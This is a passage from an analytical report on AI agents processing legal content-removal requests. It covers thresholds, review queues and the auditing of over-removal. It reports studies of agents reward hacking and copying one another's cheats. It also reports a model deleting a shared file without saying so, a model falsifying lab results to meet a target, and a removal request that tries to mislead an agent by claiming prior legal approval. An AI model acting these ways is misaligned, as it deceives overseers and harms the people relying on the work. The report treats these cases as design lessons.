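A program can read a removal request in seconds, but this does little to ease the deadline on a single request. A reviewer who takes ten minutes uses about 0.3% of a 48-hour deadline. Hearing from the uploader takes far longer, and faster reading doesn't speed up the reply. Suppose a service writes to uploaders, all of them reply, and their replies take 24 hours on average and follow the same kind of exponential curve as the removals in Truong and colleagues' simulation. Then 8% of the replies would arrive within two hours, 63% within 24 and 86% within 48.

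This argument holds for a single request but not for a queue, where fast reading helps with fact-finding under a 48-hour limit because the question reaches the uploader sooner. If a request waits 40 hours before anyone reads it, the uploader has only eight hours left to answer, and 28% of replies would arrive in time. If an agent reads the request on arrival and writes to the uploader at once, 86% would arrive in time. Under India's two-hour limit, fast reading helps very little, since at most 8% of replies would arrive in time even if the agent wrote immediately.

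The service also has to ask the uploader, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require. There can be good reasons not to ask before removing a picture, since a warning gives an abusive former partner time to save and repost it.

Some outside facts are public, and an agent with web search could collect them within minutes. It could look for Reynolds Media Group in the British company register, or for an archived copy of the Chilean investigation that predates the clone. Like identity checks, these searches would mainly catch careless senders.

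There is usually no record of consent to check, and better reasoning can't make up for that. Under Bayes' rule, reading a request multiplies the odds that it is valid by the ratio of how likely a genuine sender is to write it to how likely an impostor is to write it. If 80% of requests are valid, the odds start at 4 to 1. An impostor can copy the wording of a genuine request, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 4 to 1, however intelligent the reader is.

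Other evidence can shift the odds. If the complaining account's history were ten times as common among impostors as among genuine victims, the chance that the request was valid would fall from 80% to 29%. Asking the uploader might also shift the odds, but he may simply contradict the complainant and say that she agreed.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

When the deciding fact is missing, a model should answer that it can't tell. Tests of general knowledge suggest that many models are bad at this. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, designed a test that penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

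Artificial Analysis also calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In September, it reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But a low rate is not enough to make a model useful. The lowest rate in the firm's *All evaluations* is 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, presumably because it can answer very few questions correctly and declines almost all the others.

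The test did not involve removal requests, and the problem could be smaller there, because missing evidence of consent is visible in the request, whereas nothing alerts a model when it misremembers an obscure date. But if models did guess about consent as freely as they guess about facts, a service couldn't rely on them to pick out doubtful requests for human review, because they would seldom report any doubt.

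### Meeting the target by improper means

An agent may also meet its target in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two recent Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage, but deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

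Gray Swan didn't test removal requests either, so 0.8% is not an estimate of the share of requests that a compliance agent would mishandle. But an agent with a target of no expired requests might show the same behaviour by removing everything in the last hour before the deadline, or by declaring difficult requests incomplete, since only a valid request starts the clock under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The first shortcut would remove too much content and the second too little, but both would look like success on a dashboard that counts missed deadlines.

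When a service runs many agents that share a record of past decisions, the agents may copy one another's shortcuts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. These experiments weren't about content moderation, but an agent that uses earlier removals as precedents would be in a similar position if some of those removals were shortcuts.

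### Could cheaper review reduce over-removal?

In much copyright work, services stopped examining each request individually because paying people to do it cost too much. In the earlier example, where a wrongful removal cost the service $5 and a request had an 80% chance of being valid, a review was worth at most $1. A ten-minute review by a person paid $18 an hour costs $3, so the service would skip it.

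An AI review can cost far less. Artificial Analysis puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $3.26 per task on its general test of intelligence, and the model writes about 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each one. If cost rose in proportion to output length, a 1,000-token check would cost about 12 cents, which would make it affordable again to examine every request individually.

The service might not act on the model's result. Suppose that the model recognises every unfounded request but also wrongly rejects 1% of the valid ones. A request it calls unfounded then still has a 3.8% chance of being valid. In that example, the service removes material whenever this chance is above 0.9%, so it would remove the material anyway. It would follow the model only if the model rejected fewer than about one in 425 valid requests. If a wrongful removal cost the service $500 instead of $5, the threshold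 would rise to 48.5%, and using the same imperfect model would keep lawful posts up. Cheap review therefore reduces over-removal only if the service also has a reason to avoid it.

In 2025 Meta set out to make fewer wrongful removals under its own content rules. TechRound, a business news site, reports that it used LLMs to take apparently harmless posts out of its review queues when the models were confident. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of viewed content to 0.07–0.08%, and violent material rose to about 0.09%, which Meta partly attributed to tuning its filters to avoid false takedowns.

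In India, where Meta risks losing its safe harbour, its automated search for copies coincided with the hundredfold rise in restricted items. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because finding copies is a different task from judging posts, but they show Meta using automation to take down far more material in India and to leave more up elsewhere.

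## How should such an agent be specified?

A specification sets out which actions the agent may take, what must be true before it takes each one, and what happens when time runs out. The law settles some of this, and research helps with a little more. The rest are design choices that a service could reasonably make differently.

### Six permitted actions

| Action | When the agent may take it | Basis |
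|---|---|---|
| Reject as incomplete | Something the statute demands is missing, and the agent can't find the material without it | Law: an incomplete request starts no deadline |
| Ask for more | One or two specific facts could change the decision | Law for some DMCA notices and EU orders; otherwise a proposal |
| Restrict temporarily | Waiting could do harm that nobody can undo | Proposal |
| Remove | The law compels it, or the request scores above the removal threshold | Law for the duty; proposal for the threshold |
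| Keep up | The request scores below the threshold and no law compels removal | Law, where it leaves the service a choice |
| Pass to a person | The agent is unsure, or a mistake would be serious | Research on moderation models |

The agent should reject a request as incomplete only as a last resort. If a woman forgets to sign her request but gives the exact address of the picture, the agent can hide the picture and ask her for the signature.

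The agent also needs limits on the combined effect of its actions. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla et al., 2026) describes customer-service agents that each pay a customer compensation within their own limit but together exceed the company's cap. Similarly, three agents could each uphold one copyright complaint against a YouTube channel and together close the whole channel. A person should therefore approve any action that affects more than the reported material and its copies.

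### Setting the threshold by harm

The threshold formula works just as well with harm to people in place of the service's own costs. If wrongly leaving an item up does r times as much harm as wrongly removing it, the agent should remove it when the probability that the request is valid is above

1 / (1 + r)

For an intimate image, r might be 20, which gives a threshold of about 5%. For a complete copy of a film, r might be 1, which gives 50%. If someone calls a news report defamatory, a wrongful removal might do four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, which gives 80%.

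These ratios are assumptions, and the people accountable for the service should choose and publish them. The exact figure often matters little. Halving r for intimate images only raises the threshold to 9%, and if 80% of requests are valid, a typical one is well above the threshold either way. If 80% of complaints about news reports were also valid, a typical one would be exactly at the threshold for news, so careful review would help most there.

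A service that receives a valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, or a valid EU removal order, has to remove the material whatever it thinks of the balance of harms. The agent should then comply as narrowly as the law allows, without extending the removal to similar pictures or penalising the uploader's account. It should record that the law compelled the removal and that nobody judged the claim. The company's lawyers should decide whether to refuse and defend the refusal in court. Under the DMCA, by contrast, a service may keep disputed material up if it accepts the risk of losing its safe harbour.

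A threshold of 5% also requires the agent's scores to be accurate probabilities. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, to a range of moderation models. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. The usual correction divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted to cases with known answers. For the most overconfident model, the constant was 9. If a compliance agent were equally overconfident, a request that it scored at 1% would have a corrected score of about 38%. Without the correction, the agent would leave an intimate image online even though the corrected score was well above the threshold.

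These were small models, and leading models may do better. But any correction depends on the mix of requests, so the service would have to refit it during a flood of false reports. Hu also found that one model flagged 85% of harmless items while another missed 54% of harmful ones, so a service may want different models for intimate images and for satire.

### What happens when time runs out

Meta has left reported material up by default. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated nude on Instagram that resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system automatically closed the report and then the user's appeal. The picture stayed up until the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took the case. In a second case, software removed a similar picture of an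 American public figure, and Meta's system automatically closed the uploader's appeal. The Board agreed with that removal, but the system could have closed a valid appeal in the same way.

Germany's 2021 copyright law for upload platforms sets the default by type of material. As Reda and Selinger (2021) explain in *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17*, software may not automatically block an upload that meets three conditions. It must use less than half of a protected work, combine it with other content, and either be very short and non-commercial (under 15 seconds of video, for example) or carry the uploader's statement that the use is lawful. If the copyright owner complains, the upload stays online until a person at the platform has reviewed it. Trusted owners can have it blocked immediately, but only after a person on their side has checked it and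 declared that waiting would cause significant commercial damage.

Software can check most of these conditions without making a legal judgement. According to Reda and Selinger, the law's weak point is that it doesn't give licensed or public-domain material the same protection and doesn't stop false claims of ownership.

The table applies the same idea more widely. The thresholds come from the assumed ratios above, and the service would set the copyright deadlines itself.

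| Material | Removal threshold | Still undecided at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image, valid US request | None; the law compels removal | Remove, keep a sealed copy until a person has decided |
| EU order on terrorist content | None, unless the order has manifest errors | Remove |
| Complete copy of a film or song | 50% | Remove, restore if the uploader was right |
| Short extract, parody or review | 80% | Keep up until a person has looked |
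| News report or satire that someone calls defamatory | 80% | Keep up until a person has looked |

Whether a service can undo the harm of a removal depends on the timing as well as the type of material. For example, restoring an article about a candidate after the vote repairs little of the damage. Where the law does not require removal by default, the agent should check whether the material concerns an election, a trial or another scheduled event before applying that default.

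### Saving human time for doubtful cases

A model that may only answer yes or no can't indicate when a case is uncertain. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let models also answer that the evidence was inconclusive or the rule unclear. They then trained a second, simpler model to predict the first model's errors from these answers and the confidence scores. If evidence is missing, an experienced reviewer should look at the case or someone should ask the parties. If the rule is unclear, a lawyer's answer can settle later cases too.

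In a test on text posts with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the method sent 148 items to human reviewers, compared with 331 under the best simple confidence rule. Reviews and errors together cost $38 with the method and $132 with the simple rule, which was slightly more than the $127 it would have cost to trust the model every time. The method helped less with videos in 12 languages, where three of the nine models gained nothing.

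Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose. A review cost 64% as much as an error, so a perfectly accurate review is worth paying for only if the model has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. If harm to a victim made an error cost 100 times as much as a review, the same review would be worth paying for whenever the chance of error was above 1%.

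Sending a model's low-confidence cases to human reviewers helps only if the model is wrong more often on those cases. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model had the lowest confidence, the best model's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% on the remaining items, but another model's fell only from about 32% to 25%.

Reviewers can also run out of time. A fixed rule, such as sending a person every request that scores between 30% and 70%, overloads reviewers on busy days and leaves them idle on quiet ones. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that changes with the queue. A post goes to a person only if the harm a review is expected to prevent exceeds the harm from making other posts wait, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In the paper's simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules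 that ignore the queue.

The model assumes that reviewers are always right and has no legal deadlines. It also gives priority to whichever type of post has the longest queue, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review. Someone could exploit this by flooding the copyright queue to draw reviewers away from intimate images. A compliance agent would therefore need reviewers reserved for each type of material, and an internal deadline well before the legal one. For a 48-hour request, the agent could send doubtful cases to reviewers by hour 6 and expect a decision by hour 24, leaving a day to fix any problems.

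### Using a sender's record

*The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (Husovec, 2018) proposes a quality standard for copyright notices that programs generate. A service would accept them only from senders who have proved their identity and whose notices contain a negligible share of errors, with the average human error rate as a starting point for the limit. The service could suspend automated filing for senders who exceeded the limit, but they could still submit valid claims by hand. Filing by hand would be expensive for a company that reports millions of addresses, which would give it a reason to avoid errors. Husovec cites research in which some companies sending notices to Google already had error rates below 1%.

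The full proposal would need new law. A service can implement part of it today because the DMCA, which requires it to name an agent to receive notices, doesn't require it to offer a tool for sending them in bulk.

A standard for bulk senders doesn't help with people who report once. For them, the agent can start from the overall rate for that type of request. If 80% of requests about intimate images are valid, it could treat every new sender as someone with ten earlier requests, eight of them valid. After n more requests, of which v were valid, the estimate is

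(8 + v) / (10 + n)

A first-time victim's request starts with an estimated 80% chance of being valid, and one mistaken request lowers her estimate to 73%. A sender with only four valid requests out of 40 has an estimate of 24%. That is still above the 5% threshold for intimate images, so a bad record would be a reason to involve a person early rather than to ignore the request.

Only requests that someone has checked should count toward a sender's record. Otherwise, a sender whose false reports succeed would build up an excellent one. A sender can also start again at 80% under a new name, as the companies in the Carbonara case could have done, so the agent should compare wording and timing across accounts. Ten requests with the same text may come from one person. Ma and colleagues list false corroboration from a shared source among 13 risks for groups of agents.

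### Report text, reasons and targets

A request written to mislead the agent might claim that the service's legal team has already approved the removal. If the agent acts on that claim, the sender has in effect made the decision.

One safeguard is to separate reading a request from acting on it. A model with no power to remove anything reads the request and fills in a fixed form with the sender, the material and the grounds. Ordinary software then applies the rules to the form. A sender might still get a false entry into the form, but couldn't make the software follow instructions written in the request. The agent should process captions, uploaders' replies and web pages through the same two steps.

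The FTC's guidance tells platforms to number each request and to tell people that they removed the content "or if not, why". An alert from the law firm Wiley, *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026), notes that the agency's chairman had given similar advice that goes beyond the plain text of the statute. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) adds that platforms should be ready to show that they comply. A useful record would also contain the evidence, the score, the threshold and the version of the model and rules. The agent should save these before it acts, because a model's later explanation may not match what produced the decision.

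Rewarding an agent only for closing requests on time encourages the shortcuts seen in tests of reward hacking. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 others so they qualified. Nine of the 12 models deliberately broke rules in at least a quarter of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

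Softer wording didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 broke rules in 25% of runs when the prompt only mentioned the target and in 17.5% when it demanded the result, a difference that could easily be chance. It seems safer to remove the agent's opportunity to break rules. Separate software can time each request, and a different program can decide whether the request is complete. The service can then judge the agent on punctuality and on a checked sample of its decisions, counting both over-removal and under-removal. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents planning trips met fewer of their constraints as the interaction grew longer, which is a reason to start each removal request in a fresh session.

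### One request over 48 hours

Suppose a local news site posts a photograph on a social network. It shows a partly undressed woman at a demonstration, with enough of her body visible to count as intimate under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Someone claiming to be the woman sends a removal request with all four required items and says she never agreed to publication. The news site replies that this is a news photograph.

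The law is harder on the news site than one might expect. U.S. Congress limited the act's criminal ban on publishing such pictures of adults to those that are not "a matter of public concern". It put no such limit in the duty to remove them. The news site may have committed no crime, yet the network may still have to take the photograph down. (The photograph could stay on the news site's own pages, which the act generally doesn't cover.)

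The wording leaves the network a little discretion. A request must include any relevant information that helps the platform "determine" that publication lacked consent, which suggests that Congress expected platforms to use some judgement. The FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply". No known case has tested either phrase.

**Hour 0.** Software records the time, confirms the four items and gives the request a number. The agent finds the photograph and hides it, but leaves the headline and article text up. It asks the news site where the photographer took the picture and whether the woman agreed to publication. It offers to show a cropped version immediately, since a picture with nothing intimate arguably falls outside the act. It asks the sender for a way to confirm that she is the person shown, but doesn't demand a passport.

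**At hour 6**, the news site sends links to two other newspapers that covered the demonstration, and the agent confirms that both published the same photograph. This is strong evidence that it is a news photograph, but not that the woman agreed to its publication. The agent marks the evidence of consent as missing and the rule on news as unclear. It passes the case to a reviewer with legal training, who has until hour 24.

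At hour 24, the reviewer considers who sent the request. Under Meta's rules, as the Oversight Board describes them, a report can indicate a lack of consent if the person reporting visibly matches the person shown or shares their name. If the sender's other photographs match the woman, the reviewer removes the picture, unless the company's lawyers choose to defend it. A match isn't proof, because an impostor could have copied those photographs. If instead the account is a day old and its statement repeats several rejected requests against the same news site word for word, the sender is probably not the woman. That would make the request invalid, so the reviewer restores the picture, though the network risks a penalty if that judgement is wrong.

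**At hour 47**, if nobody has decided, the agent turns the restriction into a removal. Hiding the picture may not be enough, because the act requires platforms to "remove" it, while the clause protecting good-faith decisions mentions both removal and "disabling of access". The agent also removes known identical copies, which could include the other newspapers' posts on the network. It uses exact matching only, so cropped versions stay up. The record shows that time ran out, the news site's account receives no penalty, and the case stays in the queue until a person decides it.

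The network may have less legal protection for this removal than for most. The good-faith clause covers removals based on facts that make unlawful publication "apparent", and by hour 47 the agent has evidence suggesting that the publication was lawful.

### Does hiding first silence people, and do checks delay relief?

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship", and a temporary restriction could make that censorship faster, because a false report would take effect within minutes. For news, a day's restriction can be almost as bad as removal. If online information reaches most of its audience within about 30 hours, few people may still be interested in a photograph restored at hour 24.

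This is a good reason not to let the agent restrict articles, satire or short extracts before a person decides. It is a weaker objection to hiding a nude picture while the reporting around it stays up. The agent would also need a rule for repeated requests, or someone could keep a photograph hidden indefinitely by filing a new request every day. Once a person has decided to keep a picture up, a person should review any new request about it before the agent hides it again. The 48-hour deadline would still apply.

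Most of the extra questions don't delay relief, because the agent hides the picture before anyone answers them. Victims' advocates might still object to the delay for women whose pictures the agent can't find or doesn't recognise as intimate. If this happened in 2% of 1,000 genuine requests, 20 women could wait up to a day for a reviewer, and longer if the reviewer missed the internal deadline.

Questions can also wear people down, and a woman may stop replying because she is exhausted or frightened. The service shouldn't restore the picture just because she is silent, or just because the uploader claims without support that it is news, since an abusive former partner can make that claim as easily as an editor can.

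## How can over-removal be measured and audited?

An agent can follow every rule in its specification and still remove lawful material. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing its decisions with ground truth, and the statistics that services usually publish don't include that comparison.

### Why the usual statistics don't measure error

Readers can't judge errors from a removal rate unless they know how many of the requests were justified, and the lack of that information was the main gap in the NetzDG reports. A rising rate may mean only that services and senders agree more often. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of research on content removal, describes a European code of conduct under which expert organisations reported hate speech to platforms. The platforms complied with 28% of the reports in the code's first evaluation and 59% in the second, which the European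 Commission called "important progress". Outsiders couldn't see the posts, so they couldn't tell whether the extra removals were correct.

Speed is no better as a measure, since an agent that removed everything on arrival would be the fastest. A low appeal rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. In 2013, the Motion Picture Association of America released figures showing eight counter-notices for more than 25 million web addresses its members had reported.

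Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, gives the example of a service that removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals after appeals. If the reversals were genuine corrections, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the service missed a target of 3%. This holds even though the people who appealed were unrepresentative, because any further errors could only raise the total. The service could have met the target only if more than 36% of the reversals were not genuine corrections, such as posts restored out of goodwill.

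"Wrong" here means contrary to the service's own standard, which may differ from the law. The true error rate could also be far above the minimum. A fall in reversals is not evidence of improvement, since a service can reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals.

### Two error rates

An audit needs one figure for over-removal and another for under-removal:

share of removals that were unjustified = unjustified removals / all removals

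share of valid requests refused = valid requests refused / all valid requests

As in the threshold formula, a valid request is one where the law requires removal. In machine learning, the first figure is one minus "precision" and the second is one minus "recall". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should ask for precision and recall instead of accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, but 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic, and it missed two-thirds of the toxic ones.

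Reviewers should record separately whether the sender's claim was true and whether the law required removal. A service may have removed harmless material because it obeyed an official's mistaken order, in which case the official made the error.

The share of unjustified removals also depends on how many of the requests are unfounded. Suppose an agent wrongly grants 10% of unfounded requests and wrongly refuses 5% of valid ones. With 800 valid requests and 200 unfounded ones, it makes 780 removals, of which 20 (2.6%) are unjustified. If someone adds 400 false reports, the share rises to 7.3%, although the agent's error rates haven't changed. A breakdown by type of sender would show where the increase came from.

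Breaking down error rates by the time left before the deadline would show whether decisions change as it nears. Suppose the share of removals that are unjustified rises from 3% when the agent decides with more than 24 hours left to 15% in the last hour, while the share of valid requests refused falls from 5% to 1%. That would suggest the agent is granting requests more readily to avoid missing the deadline. If both error rates rose, the more likely cause would be haste or a tendency for difficult requests to wait longest. A service could distinguish between these explanations by handling some requests in random order, so that the time left for each one is random.

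### A random sample with blind review

To estimate the first error rate, an auditor samples removals at random and asks lawyers whether the law required each one. The lawyers shouldn't know what the agent decided, so the auditor mixes in refused requests and hides the agent's scores. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) propose in *Doing Audits Right?* that, in audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), at least two people judge each item against a written codebook and a panel of experts settle disagreements. The reviewers also shouldn't be the people who wrote the agent's rules, because anyone who misread the law when writing the rules could misread it the same way in the audit and count the agent's errors as correct decisions.

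The number of removals to check is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of about 5% within two percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or 457 removals. The number is almost the same whether the service made 100,000 removals or 100 million. A margin of one point would take about 1,825.

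Each group in a breakdown needs its own sample of 457 removals. Three types of sender and three time bands make nine groups, or 4,113 removals. If two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every removal, the audit takes about 1,370 hours, which is feasible for a large platform. To measure the share of valid requests that were refused, the auditor needs 457 *valid* requests. If 80% of requests are valid, a random sample of about 572 should contain enough.

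The formula works badly when errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors in 457 removals, it gives a margin of error of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.65%. Google removed roughly 2.7 billion addresses from its search results in 2025, so a 0.65% error rate would mean almost 18 million mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that simple confidence intervals are already too narrow when about 1% of removals are wrong.

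### Sampling for rare abuse

A simple random sample of copyright requests mostly tests the largest senders. Link-Busters sent most of the addresses reported to Google in 2025, and TorrentFreak puts the next two senders at roughly 420 million and 390 million addresses. About 80% of a random sample would therefore come from these three companies. In the 2017 data that Ibosiola and colleagues collected, a random sample of 457 addresses would have a 79% chance of including none from the less active 90% of senders.

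An auditor can divide the requests into groups, called strata, take a random sample from each, and weight the results by group size. Suppose bulk senders account for 99% of removals and first-time senders for 1%. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the second are unjustified, the overall rate is 1.29%, which hides the high rate among first-time senders. A random sample of 600 removals would include only about six requested by first-time senders. If the auditor takes 300 from each group instead, the estimate for first-time senders is accurate to within about five percentage points, and the overall estimate is only slightly less precise.

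An auditor looking for false reports could also define strata by warning signs, such as a new account, wording copied from rejected requests, or a request to remove a news article. Wei and colleagues grouped comments by an AI model's estimate of how likely each was to be toxic. In their simulation, the best version of this method halved the number of comments people had to check. An inaccurate model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still judge every sampled item.

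Platforms already sample content, but often to find violations that remain online. Sekwenz and colleagues compared the first risk assessments that large platforms produced under the DSA. Snapchat described daily random samples with a margin of error of five percentage points, while YouTube didn't give its sample size. Both platforms were looking for violations they had missed, so neither sample could detect a wrongful removal.

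### Planted requests and changed deadlines

An audit that samples real decisions is only as accurate as its reviewers' judgement. An auditor who plants a request already knows the correct answer, so researchers have used planted requests to test hosts since 2003.

The method deceives a company and takes up time its staff could spend on genuine victims. A false copyright notice may also expose the auditor to a lawsuit. To limit the harm, an auditor should report only posts made for the test, send no more reports than the test needs, and get permission from a regulator or from the service's management without warning the moderators. Under-removal is harder to test, because posting unlawful material may itself be a crime. Truong and colleagues consider experiments with illegal content ethically impermissible. Using fictional people, as in the audit of X, protects real victims, but terrorist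 propaganda is unsafe to post even if its author is invented.

An auditor can also run the same old requests through a copy of the agent twice, changing only the time left before the deadline. If the agent keeps a satirical post with 40 hours left but removes it with one hour left, the deadline caused the removal. This test would isolate the effect of time on the agent, but not on human reviewers or an overloaded queue.

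When a law changes a deadline, auditors can compare error rates before and after, and should do the same for a type of material whose deadline did not change. If the share of intimate-image removals that were unjustified rose from 5% to 9% after their deadline became shorter, while the share for copyright material, with an unchanged deadline, rose from 5% to 6%, the new deadline might explain about three points of the four-point increase. The same reviewers should judge both periods without knowing which period each case comes from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, an auditor needs about 2,200 removals from each period.

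### What the public data can show

The Lumen archive held about 43 million notices covering almost ten billion web addresses by mid-2025, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. Researchers can read the notices and often the pages they target, because a page removed from search results usually stays online. But the archive is much better for measuring bad requests than bad removals because, as Lumen warns, the presence of a notice doesn't show whether the recipient acted on it. Google, for example, sends Lumen copies of notices whether or not it complies with them.

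Lumen also depends on companies to share notices voluntarily, and it decides who gets automated access to search the archive. In Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations*, a researcher complains that Lumen refused such access in 2026 for a study of one prolific sender, though this is only the researcher's account.

The EU's database of moderation decisions is larger but contains less that an auditor could check. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million records that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The records describe each decision but don't include the material or identify the post, so nobody can judge from them whether a removal was right.

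Platforms' counts of their moderation actions are unreliable. Snapchat's records list about 1.76 million actions that followed ordinary notices of illegal content, but its own report for the same period lists 2,961. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found records in which the moderation date was earlier than the date the post was published.

The DSA also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The table shows error rates calculated from some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

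| Platform, second half of 2025 | Reported accuracy | Removals that were wrong | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 4% | 48% |
| Instagram | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| X | 98.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 13.7% | 99.9% |

Facebook can report an accuracy of 100% and still miss almost half of all violations, presumably because the vast majority of posts break no rule. YouTube's last figure is hard to interpret, especially since YouTube reported missing only 0.04% of violations in advertisements. It may have calculated the two figures differently.

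The DSA doesn't specify which data platforms should use to calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could use a checked sample of decisions, or count every decision that nobody overturned as correct. With the second method, a platform that granted fewer appeals would appear more accurate. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to set an accuracy target in advance.

Since the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires no public figures, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* proposed on the day the removal duty began that platforms voluntarily publish:

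- the number of requests, and the shares they granted and rejected as invalid;
- the average time to removal;
- the number of removals they later reversed;
- the number of different people the requests concerned;
- the names of companies that send requests on behalf of others, and how many each sent.

These figures would show how much people use the law and might reveal unusually active senders. They wouldn't provide an error rate, because the platform decides which requests are invalid. Platforms could also publish the two error rates from a checked sample and the number of images they removed only because time ran out.

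### What trusted flaggers noticed

Trusted flaggers are organisations that EU governments have approved to report illegal content, and platforms must give their reports priority. They keep their own records, so they can notice when the official data are incomplete. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed seven of these organisations and showed them the EU database's data on trusted flaggers' reports. One said, "It does not reflect reality". Another had sent tens of reports but thought that the database held perhaps fewer than ten of them.

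The flaggers could only guess why reports were missing. One suggested that platforms record illegal posts as breaches of their own terms. Meta's form accepts 20 addresses at a time, so some flaggers put extra ones in a free-text box, and they worried that these never reached the official records. Some of the missing reports may also have been refused. The database covers only decisions to restrict something, so it omits the refusals an auditor would need to measure under-removal.

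Seven self-selected organisations, out of 46 approved at the time, can't show how common the problem is. The researchers also didn't match the flaggers' records with the database. But the counts that Trujillo and colleagues compared support the complaint for some platforms. YouTube reported 84 actions after trusted flaggers' notices, while the database contained one. Snapchat's two figures were close, at 407 and 390.

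An auditor could match flaggers' records with platforms' records to find missing reports and measure delays, but would first have to decide when to start counting. Flaggers at a workshop that Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin held disagreed about whether to count from when they send a report or from when the platform acknowledges it. If a platform acknowledges a report after 30 hours and removes the post 20 hours later, the delay is 50 hours by the first method and 20 by the second, so whether the platform met a 48-hour limit depends on the method.

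### When auditors can't keep the evidence

An auditor needs evidence to check a removal, but keeping the worst material may be a crime or do further harm. In many countries, it is illegal for a researcher to possess sexual images of children. A woman who has had an intimate picture removed is unlikely to want a stranger to store it for an audit. If auditors leave out such cases, their error rates cover only the material that is easiest to keep.

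Reviewers could check the material before the service deletes it. Software could select removals at random, and two authorised reviewers could examine sealed copies on the service's own computers within a few days. They would record their verdict and reasons, and the service would then delete the copies. Because no later auditor could check the reviewers' work, a regulator should choose the sample and appoint at least one reviewer. This wouldn't be possible where the law forbids even a brief inspection.

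Disputes over intimate images are usually about whether the woman consented, so the reviewers often wouldn't need to see the picture. They could read the request, the uploader's reply and the account histories, and open the picture only if the parties disagreed about what it showed. An auditor could also contact the woman, but this might distress a genuine victim, and an impostor could lie again.

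In many cases, the reviewers won't be able to tell whether a removal was justified. The auditor should then report a range instead of leaving those cases out. If 23 of 457 removals were clearly unjustified and the reviewers couldn't decide another 60, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 18%. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range, because the reviewers still wouldn't know whether each woman consented.

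## How can a wrongful removal be challenged and reversed?

An audit can estimate how many removals were wrong, but restoring a post usually requires an objection from the uploader. The DMCA provides for a counter-notice, and the EU's DSA provides for a complaint to the platform and a review by an outside body. The TAKE IT DOWN Act provides no procedure for objecting.

### Counter-notices under the DMCA

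If YouTube removes a video after a copyright notice, the uploader can send a counter-notice. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the counter-notice must identify the video, give the uploader's name, address and telephone number, and include a statement under penalty of perjury.

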